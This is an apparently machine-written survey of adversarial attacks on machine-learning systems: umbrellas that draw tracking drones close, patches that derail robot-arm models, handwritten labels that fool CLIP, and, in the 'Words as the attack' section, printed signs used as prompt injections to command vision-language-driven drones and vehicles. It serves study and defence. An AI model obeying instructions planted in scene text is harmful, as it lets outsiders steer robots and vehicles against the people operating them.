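Physical evidence is still limited. *CBA* (2023), which attacks aerial detectors through the background around the target, calls physical attacks in this field "somewhat scarce". *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences, still assumes a patch on a car roof below a fixed traffic camera. Du and colleagues had satellites in mind, but satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up, so a test from 60 metres provides little evidence about whether a roof-sized patch would work from orbit.

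Radar satellites record reflected microwaves, which ordinary printed colours barely affect, so an attacker on the ground would have to change the object's shape or material, as with LiDAR. An attacker with access to the image file could still edit its pixels.

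## What changes when the model steers a robot or a drone?

A model that steers a robot works in a closed loop, like the cars in the driving simulations described earlier. Each movement changes what the camera records next, whereas a medical model's diagnosis has no effect on the next scan it receives. An open-loop test runs the model on recorded images, so the model's output can't change the next image.

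The loop can correct an attack's errors or magnify them. Suppose an attack pushes a robot arm 1 centimetre off course at every step, and the loop multiplies the existing error by g:

new error = g × old error + 1 cm

| g | What the loop does with the existing error | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Removes half of it at each step | 2 cm |
| 1 | Leaves it alone | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | Adds a tenth to it at each step | 57 cm |

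The attack is equally strong in all three cases, so an open-loop test that measures only the push at each step can't distinguish them.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Some drones can follow a person at a steady distance. The user selects the person on a screen, and a tracker draws a box around that person in every later frame. Most of these drones estimate distance from the size of the box. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size.

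*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) describes an attack that exploits this rule. The person being followed opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone. The tracker's box shrinks onto part of the pattern, so the drone flies closer to compensate.

As with road signs, apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the drone stops at

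new distance = old distance × (height of what the box now encloses / height of the person)

For a person 1.7 metres tall and a drone that starts 12 metres away, this gives:

| What the box encloses | Where the drone stops |
|---|---|
| The whole person, 1.7 m | 12 m |
| 85 cm of the umbrella | 6 m |
| 7 cm of the umbrella | 0.5 m |

A pattern that holds the tracker's box on one area can pull the drone to one distance but no closer. To cause a collision, the pattern has to keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern over a series of simulated views, each closer than the last and with a smaller target box. They also raised the tracker's confidence, because drones ignore uncertain results, and used expectation over transformation to allow for tilting and changes in colour.

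The table compares these progressive patterns with simpler ones on two trackers. The open-loop score comes from recorded video with simulated umbrellas and averages success over many thresholds for box size and confidence. The measure is strict, since a pattern that always halved the box would score only about 50%.

| Tracker and pattern | Open-loop score | Closed loop: drone within 6 m | Closed loop: drone within 0.5 m |
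|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, simple | 42.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive | 78.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, simple | 44.3% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, progressive | 50.8% | 100% | 100% |

On SiamRPN-ResNet, the progressive pattern improved the open-loop score by only 6.5 percentage points, but it changed the closed-loop result from never reaching the person to always reaching them.

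In these closed-loop tests, an operator carried the drone towards a printed umbrella from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, until the box regained its original size. Because the drone did not fly, the tests left out momentum, wind and any safety software. They also used the same person and place as the training videos. With new people in new places, the average open-loop score over four trackers was 34.0%, compared with 12.6% for umbrellas printed with a photograph of a person.

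### Flights with three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then tested their umbrellas on three commercial drones without access to the drones' software. They made ten flights with each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

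The researchers captured the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun from 9 metres and hit the HoverAir with the umbrella from half a metre. They suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks the tracker's output in ways that the two lighter drones don't.

These are system-level successes on real products, which few physical attacks have achieved. But with only ten flights, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

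Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It carried the simple pattern made for MixFormer, a pattern that resembles a standing person. The successful attacks on commercial drones therefore did not use the progressive design, which caused every white-box collision. Simple patterns also transferred better between research trackers, with an average score of 13.1%, compared with 4.0% for progressive ones. The failure of the other umbrellas suggests that opening just any patterned umbrella is not enough.

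Software that checks for inconsistent tracking gave little protection against an attacker who knew about it. One check, which flags a box that doesn't move like a pedestrian, caught the original attack 60.7% of the time. The rate fell to 2.8% after Xie and colleagues included the check in their optimisation. A second check, which compares the box with the person's pose, still flagged 52.4% of adapted attacks, but it also flagged 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella.

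Xie and colleagues note that both police and stalkers use drones to follow people, so the person holding the umbrella could be a suspect or a stalking victim.

### Patches against robot arms

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. For an arm, each movement is typically seven numbers that set the change in position, the rotation and the gripper. Researchers mostly attack these models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a run fails if the robot doesn't finish within a fixed number of steps.

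The attacker's information and control differ across three studies from 2026. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the start of a run and then places one fixed patch for the rest of it. The attacker also has some access to the model's internals, including its attention, which links each word of the instruction to regions of the image. The attacker places the patch where attention is strongest, then optimises it to shift attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply.

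This attack made OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, fail in 81.0% of runs when the attack used the first 30 frames, and in 58.7% when it used only 10. Compressing or blurring the images barely reduced the attack's success.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can submit images and instructions but sees only the movements the model returns. They add noise to an ordinary picture, then gradually remove it with an image-generating model. At each stage, they try many small variations and shift the picture towards those that bring the robot closer to a chosen movement, such as standing still. The resulting patch looks more natural than the noisy patterns of earlier attacks, but making it takes about 205,000 queries with the default settings. An attacker could more easily make that many queries on their own copy of the robot than on somebody else's.

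In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who chooses which object the robot will fail to handle. They used full access to one surrogate model to optimise a patch, then placed the patch under an object and tested it on four other models.

The table gives the share of simulated runs that failed. The figures for Liu and colleagues are the lowest and highest averages among the four target models.

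| Study | What the attacker sees | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | First 30 frames and the model's attention | – | – | 81.0% |
| Han and colleagues | Output movements only | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | A surrogate model | 1.0–7.0% | 7.8–23.8% | 50.0–74.0% |

The results can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models and patches differ. The results also include failures that the attacks did not cause. Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed almost a quarter of the time without a patch, and 39.5% of the time with an ordinary picture where the patch would go.

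The placement tests provide better evidence of control than the overall failure rates. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the same patch from under the first object to under the second. The robots completed 7 of 300 runs. In 90% of the failed runs, they handled the first object correctly, so the patch mainly disrupted their handling of the object above it. When the patch lay elsewhere on the table, the models completed between 50% and 91% of their tasks.

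### Results on real arms

Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimetre patch and mounted it facing the camera above a real robot arm. Over 50 runs per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. They did not test an unoptimised print, so some of the fall may come from having any unfamiliar pattern in view, but drops of 50 to 60 percentage points are probably too large for that to explain fully.

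Han and colleagues showed that their printed patch could repeatedly stop a real robot arm. They put the patch in view while the arm was moving a slice of bread to a basket, and the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. They give no success rate for the real arm. Liu and colleagues also report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot, but they give no rates in the main paper.

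### After the patch is gone

The bread-carrying arm recovered as soon as the patch was out of view. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often recovery is still possible after a longer attack. They used a version of OpenVLA that plans movements in groups of eight, called action chunks, which take 0.4 seconds each. They applied a patch for a set number of chunks, removed it, and let the same model continue with its remaining steps.

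A robot might fail after such an attack simply because it had moved off course. The researchers therefore also tested errors of the same size in random directions, and errors of the same size that always pushed the same way. The table gives the share of runs that still succeeded on LIBERO's longest tasks:

| What disturbed the robot | Removed after one chunk | Removed after five chunks |
|---|---|---|
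| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 93.3% | 95.7% |
| Equal errors, random directions | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| Equal errors, one fixed direction | 96.0% | 87.0% |
| Optimised patch | 70.7% | 36.2% |

Two seconds of the attack caused most runs to fail, even though the camera view was clean afterwards. The researchers did not identify why, though neither the size of the errors nor a steady push in one direction explains it. The damage was physically reversible, since no object left the workspace and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. Some might have succeeded with a longer time limit.

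A defence that detects the patch has to act quickly. Wu and colleagues trained the model to continue correctly with the patch still in view. On the long tasks, switching to this version after one chunk raised success from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching after five raised it only to 20.5%. Ordinary adversarial training did about as well. All these tests used simulation, with a digital patch fixed to one part of the image, so the effect on real robots remains unmeasured.

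### Words as the attack

Some robots use models that can read, so an attacker can use written words instead of optimised patterns. This weakness became widely known in 2021 through CLIP, the model that DiffSign uses to keep its posters close to a description. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever was written on the label. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

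CLIP turns pictures and text into embeddings in the same space and chooses the description closest to the picture. Words written in the picture move its embedding towards their meaning, so CLIP's choice depends on the label as well as the object's appearance. A later benchmark, SCAM, tested 99 vision-language models on photographs with handwritten labels and found that accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

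Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, examined what happens when a robot acts on such a mistake. In a simulated home, they placed stickers naming the object the robot was looking for. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 runs, and in some of these the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot stored the wrong label in a 3D map, so the error remained after the sticker was out of view, much as some cars keep a detected sign in memory.

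The test shows how a reading error can spread, but not how common the weakness is. The robot's original detector did not respond to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP and let it override the detector to represent other robots that rely on CLIP. They also selected the 59 runs from 1,199 because they could clearly attribute any failure in them to the stickers.

A printed sign can work as a prompt injection against larger vision-language models, as text inside medical scans did. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) targeted systems in which such a model writes a command and other software carries it out. Displaying an instruction was not always enough. One driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

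CHAI therefore searches for effective wording and also for the best colour, font, size and position. It tests each sign on many images of a scene, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the exact camera view. The attacker needs the model's answers and its standing instructions, but not its internals. The highest success rates were:

| System | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Drone searching for a described object, simulated | 95.5% |
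| Driving model, simulated | 81.8% |
| Drone choosing an emergency landing site, simulated | 72.8% |
| Real robotic vehicle | At least 87% |

These are the best results for each system, so typical rates may be lower. The signs worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. People nearby can read them too, but an attacker could show the message on a display and delete it afterwards.

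A sign can cause harm without giving the robot an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. Even a correct answer can then arrive too late for a moving robot.

An attack that uses a sign still has to work after the camera has captured and processed the image. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that existing attacks often cope poorly with varied physical conditions and depend on a particular task or model. Defences are also incomplete. One defence switches off the parts of CLIP that pass on information about written words, which reduces the errors those words cause but doesn't eliminate them.

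### A broader test of models for physical tasks

Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, compared 12 attacks on 13 vision-language models. The models answered 832 questions about driving, robot manipulation and other physical scenes. The attacker had no access to the models and could not adjust an attack after seeing their answers. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the error rate without an attack is the proper baseline:

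| Attack | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Small patch designed to be physically realistic | 33.0% |
| Unoptimised blend with a misleading image | 44.8% |
| Misleading text in an extra image | 49.4% |
| Strongest faint perturbation of the whole image | 54.6% |
| Misleading instruction added to the written prompt | 64.8% |

The attack closest to a real sticker had almost no effect. The strongest attack required control of the written prompt, which a person holding a sign doesn't have. The extra image also differs from a sign within the scene. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well CHAI's signs would work on these models.

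Larger models were not reliably safer. Within one family, the 122-billion-parameter version answered 64.3% of the prompts with misleading instructions incorrectly, compared with 63.7% for the 9-billion-parameter version. A defence that cleaned up the text reduced the error rate on such prompts from 65.6% to 43.9% on nine models, but did not help against text inside an image. RedPhys scores single answers, so it can't show whether a robot would correct an error or make it worse.

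### An opponent's legal moves

An attacker can also fool a model without altering any image, by acting in the same environment. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and an adversarial policy chooses actions that make another agent fail. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won by falling to the ground in odd positions, which made the runner stumble without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the attack largely stopped working.

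The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The attacker could influence the game only by making legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network during training. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs.

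The attack's most effective strategy gets KataGo, a Go program, to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled human could learn it and win without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a switch from a convolutional network to a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new forms of the ring strategy.

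## Which features of a domain raise or lower an attack's success?

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker has the model itself, may make large changes to the input, and can feed the altered input directly to the model. Input size and the spread of the data probably matter too, but the evidence for their effect is more theoretical.

Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable because the papers differ in goals, budgets, targets and definitions of success. TextFooler's success on film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9% when researchers tightened only the rules for a valid change. The road-sign attack RP2 hid a sign in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success against a car that stores the signs it has detected was 6.6%.

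Shapira and colleagues' tool rates an attack using both its published success and the system owner's answers about how easily a particular attacker could alter the model's inputs and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Studies that change one condition at a time are more informative. In the stop-sign tests by Lu and colleagues, the pattern had to be more visible to work across many views, and more visible still to work in print. Penalising large changes altered the pattern's appearance but did not make it faint. Digital attacks on a face detector also needed much larger changes to work across many views.

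In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024) attacked detectors of phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, and varied what the attacker could access. Realistic changes to a page made detection 3% to 10% worse, though some detectors resisted them. Changing both the page and the numbers that the detector computes from it could cut the detection rate from 0.95 to 0, but few real attackers can access those numbers.

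### Does a larger input make a model more vulnerable?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs, d. If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, then for small changes

rise in loss ≈ ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

where g_i is the gradient of the loss for input i. The sum has d terms, so it would grow in proportion to d if the terms stayed the same size. But developers usually start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, which keeps signals from growing or fading between layers. The sum therefore grows as d × 1/√d = √d.

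This corrects the rule of Goodfellow and colleagues, which predicts growth in proportion to d if the weights stay the same size. The linear classifiers used earlier to illustrate that rule already had smaller weights for the larger input, so with 100 times as many pixels, the same faint change moved the score only ten times as far.

The proof covers many standard designs, but only before training, and it excludes networks with shortcuts between layers, such as ResNet. To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged small photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. They then trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. The largest photographs had 64 times as many inputs as the smallest, so the theory predicts a gradient sum eight times as large. The measured sums grew with √d, as predicted, and vulnerability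 rose with them, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

Larger inputs need not make a network more vulnerable, though. Enlarging a picture by copying its pixels adds no information, so a network could average each block of copies and be as robust as it is on the small picture. Stronger adversarial training weakened the link between input size and vulnerability and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then.

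The result also depends on allowing the attacker to change each pixel by the same amount at every picture size. If the l2 budget is fixed instead, the theory predicts no growth.

The number of inputs the attacker controls may matter more than the total number. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates the two by confining the perturbation to a chosen part of the input space. But neither number predicts success well across domains. The insulated coat that hid people from a heat camera had only 108 adjustable values, and the traffic classifier that A2PM fooled 89.2% of the time used only four fields. Both attackers could make large changes, which the square-root argument doesn't cover.

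### Does the spread of the data matter?

A second theory attributes vulnerability to the data. In 2018, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied data on concentric spheres, and Shafahi and colleagues studied data spread over the whole input space. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, both studies found that robustness is harder to achieve in higher dimensions.

A sphere of radius 1 shows why. In d dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√d from zero. Suppose a classifier makes mistakes only where the first coordinate exceeds 2.33/√d, which is about 1% of the sphere:

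| Dimensions | Share of points misclassified | Distance from a typical point to the nearest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.0023 |

Accuracy stays at 99%, but the attacker needs a smaller and smaller change. Putting all the mistakes in one cap is also the best case for the defender, because any other arrangement covering 1% of the sphere would be at least as close to the other points on average.

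Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs aren't spread out like this. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so extra pixels should help a classifier. When they enlarged photographs, vulnerability rose even though the pictures contained nothing new, which supports their objection.

The data can still limit any model's robustness, but most models may be far from that limit. On the loan records described earlier, five networks with similar ordinary accuracy had robust accuracies from 0% to 53.6%. All five used the same records, so the differences came from the networks and their training.

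### How well do attacks transfer to commercial services?

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested attacks on four commercial image-recognition services without access to the models. They combined surrogate models, training methods and attacks into 180 settings, and used each setting to alter the same 200 photographs. They used another 200 for a second task, classifying faces by gender.

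The services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from those of the surrogates. The researchers therefore matched labels by hand and ignored those with low confidence. An attack succeeded if no remaining label fitted the original object. The first two columns of results are averages over all settings that used ResNet surrogates:

| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Correct label missing after random noise |
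|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

For the last column, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per picture, stopping when one fooled the surrogate. This noise did better than the average attack even though it used no gradients. Some of the services' errors may therefore come from difficulty with noisy pictures rather than from weaknesses they share with the surrogate. The first column also counts any photograph that a service would have got wrong without an attack.

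The choice of service explained 64.5% of the variation in the first column, the choice of attack another 24%, and the way the surrogate was trained only about 1%. The one-step gradient attack did better than PGD by 7 percentage points and better than Carlini and Wagner's attack by 12. It also survived printing best in 2016. In both cases, the attacks fitted most closely to one model or file lost the most when conditions changed.

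These results seem to conflict with the medical studies, where shared pretraining usually helped attacks transfer. In Mao and colleagues' tests, attacks built on a pretrained surrogate removed the correct label from the service's output slightly less often, but got the service to return the surrogate's wrong label slightly more often. The medical researchers trained both models, so they knew what the two had in common, whereas an outsider attacking a commercial service doesn't know which similarities to copy.

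An attack made for one model can transfer very well to another when the two really are similar. In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues altered company logos in ways that users may overlook. For 17 of 18 brands, logos made to fool the phishing detector PhishIntention also fooled Phishpedia, which shares much of its design, 80% to 100% of the time.

Success rates also vary widely in newer tests on closed products. Hiding attacks on production cars worked in 2 of 30 set-ups, while DiffSign's posters had a 97% success rate. If each altered picture has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who tries 30 pictures still has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

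### What does feedback cost the attacker?

Confidence scores let an attacker improve a perturbation gradually. If a change lowers the score for the correct label from 0.90 to 0.88, the attacker keeps it. Testing each value in a 224 × 224 colour picture separately would take about 150,000 queries for a single step, so practical methods change many values at once.

When the system returns only a label, most small changes to a picture don't affect the output. The attacker can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original. The attacker finds where the label changes by repeatedly halving the interval between the two pictures, which takes about ten queries to be accurate to a thousandth of the starting distance. But this search covers only one direction, and the attacker has to repeat it in many others.

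A query limit slows attacks that need many queries. The black-box patch for a robot arm needed about 205,000, which would take 205 days at 1,000 a day. The owner could also notice and block the account. Hiding scores and limiting queries don't stop an attack made entirely on a surrogate, or one tested on a product the attacker has bought.

Some systems give an outsider almost no feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that network intrusion detectors aren't built for outsiders to query. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers aim to block attacks at scale, including repeated queries. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer who loses an account may not know which message or model caused it.

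The number of queries also measures only part of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, entrants altered ten phishing pages to fool seven models without changing how the pages looked. A perfect score took at least 70 queries, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should count people's time as well as queries.

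### Why might a defence fail against another kind of change?

Adversarial training makes a model robust to the changes it practises on, which can leave it weak against others. Compare two linear classifiers that read 10,000 pixels and both give a stop sign a score of 2. The first gives every pixel a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The second gives 100 neighbouring pixels weights of 0.5 or −0.5 and ignores the rest. Each reports a stop sign when the score is above zero:

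| Attack | Score, even weights | Score, concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Haze: every pixel changes by 0.03 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Patch: 100 neighbouring pixels change by up to 1 | 1 | −48 |

A developer who trained only against haze would prefer the second classifier, but a patch easily defeats it. The hardened malware detector Sec-SVM instead spreads its weights more evenly.

Training a network against one kind of perturbation can also protect it against similar kinds. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks against faint l2 or l∞ perturbations, and either type of training helped against both. The two measures of sensitivity rose and fell together, as they would if sensitivity were spread fairly evenly over the inputs. Sensitivity is not spread evenly in the second classifier above, and the experiment did not cover patches.

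Tabular models showed a similar gap between attacks that followed the data's rules and attacks that ignored them.

### What does a certified patch defence guarantee?

A certified patch defence proves, for a given picture, that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer. One design classifies many narrow vertical strips of the picture separately and takes a vote, so a patch can change only the votes of the strips it touches.

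Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide and the defence uses 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, with one starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips. In the worst case, it moves 51 votes from the leading label to the runner-up:

| Votes without a patch | Worst case with a patch | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 150 for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit" | 99 to 91 | Yes |
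| 140 for "stop sign", 50 for "speed limit" | 89 to 101 | No |

The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the patch, even if the attacker knows the defence. It is therefore stronger than a good result against known attacks, because a new attack may overturn that result.

But the guarantee covers only changes that fit the assumption. A wider patch, a second patch elsewhere or a pattern covering a whole garment could exceed 51 strips. A sticker also fills more of the picture as a car approaches, so it may fit the limit at 30 metres and exceed it at 5. The certificate doesn't show that the original answer was right, so researchers usually report the share of pictures that are both correct and certified.

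### Do real attackers use these methods?

Real attackers seem to rely mostly on simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

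This sample can't rule out attackers who compute gradients. It contained only pages that left the detector unsure, and a highly successful adversarial page would look safe to the detector and never reach a human reviewer. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove such attacks don't occur, and they call for forensic methods to detect them.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, provide broader evidence from 451,514 real phishing pages. They examined 1,000 pages missed by each of four detectors that compare logos. Visible differences, such as a missing, recoloured or outdated logo, accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses, though an outdated logo may result from the attacker's carelessness rather than an attempt to evade detection.

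In the remaining misses, the logos looked much like the real ones. Some had similarity scores below the detection threshold, which the researchers say could indicate deliberate manipulation, though ordinary differences between logos could also produce such scores.

Ji and colleagues also compared simple changes with computed perturbations on the same detectors. They placed altered logos on copies of real pages with lookalike web addresses. The table gives the share of pages detected, so a lower figure means a more successful attack:

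| Logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Altered with PGD | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |

Blurring or removing the logo, which anyone can do, worked much better than PGD. But the test measured only detection, and a page without a logo may fool fewer people. The PGD changes were also meant to be hard to see. Hao and colleagues allowed larger changes, and their attack was much more effective.

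Some attackers avoid the model altogether by cloaking, which hides the harmful page from automated scanners. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies before recipients reported them. The researchers had to build a tool that overcomes cloaking to analyse the messages.

An attacker can make adversarial examples without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. A logo blurred to fool a detector is also an adversarial example. The evidence therefore suggests only that gradient-based attacks are uncommon, and deliberate evasion may still be common.

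Recent incident data don't settle how common adversarial examples are:

- *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 26 attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. A keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 254 "attacks", but a keyword can match many kinds of event.
- The AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The total covers all kinds of alleged harm and near-harm from AI.
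- *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* collected 7,714 incidents involving language models. Of the 6,639 it could classify, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

Some catalogued attacks are also demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. One of its categories covers academics who attacked realistic or production systems without malice. It is unclear who would want to carry out these attacks maliciously.

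Prompt injection may be spreading faster because it needs only words. *awesome ai agent attacks*, a public list of incidents, reports that Google found 32% more web pages with malicious hidden instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. The entry gives no starting number, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

### The main domains compared

The table applies the five defining questions to the main domains. The results in the last column come from different kinds of test, so they can't be used to rank the domains.

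| Domain | What can the attacker alter? | What must stay intact? | What lies between the change and the model? | What feedback does the attacker get? | What counts as success, and one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | A sign's face, or a poster nearby | Enough of the sign's look to avoid suspicion | Printer, weather, distance, camera | Little until a car passes | The car acts on the wrong reading. Hiding attacks worked on production cars in 2 of 30 set-ups. |
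| Laser and heat sensors | Light pulses, mirrors, object shapes, heat | Often only an ordinary appearance | The sensor's physics, filtering and calibration | Tests on a similar sensor | The system misses an obstacle or invents one. An insulated coat hid its wearer outdoors 76.9% of the time. |
| Surveillance cameras | Clothing, glasses, a vehicle's surface | Normal movement and a plausible look | Folds, pose, distance, camera | Usually none from the real camera | No usable record remains. A T-shirt fooled a detector in 57% of frames. |
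| Speech | A recording or broadcast | What listeners think they hear | Loudspeaker, room, microphone, audio processing | A transcript or the device's response | The device obeys. *Devil's Whisper* worked on 10 of 10 files but never over the air in a later test. |
| Malware | Code that leaves the harm working | The program's function | Automatic cleaning and feature extraction | Sometimes a verdict | Working malware goes undetected. An attack evaded two Android detectors with 73% to 90% of the malware they had caught. |
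| Network traffic and tables | Fields the sender or applicant controls | A valid, consistent record | Recalculated fields and validity checks | Often none, or only a decision | The system accepts a harmful record. A2PM changed 89.2% of a traffic model's answers. |
| Text | Characters, words or whole sentences | Often the meaning | Filters and splitting into tokens | Scores, labels or replies | The label changes but the meaning doesn't. Strict synonym attacks succeeded 5% to 15% of the time. |
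| Medical scans | Every pixel, for someone who handles the file | The scan's look and the patient's identity | Almost nothing for an edited file | Tests on a surrogate | A false diagnosis is accepted. A change of 1/255 cut accuracy on three tasks to below 0.5%. |
| Aerial images | A roof or the ground around a vehicle | The vehicle's normal use | Height, blur, weather, camera | Usually none | The vehicle goes unseen. One patch worked in 69.1% of simulated frames from 19 to 30 metres up, but 3.6% from above 50. |
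| Robots and drones | Objects, patches or signs in view | Often very little | The camera and the robot's own movement | The robot's visible behaviour | The robot fails or moves dangerously. An umbrella drew two light drones to within half a metre in 60% and 80% of flights. |
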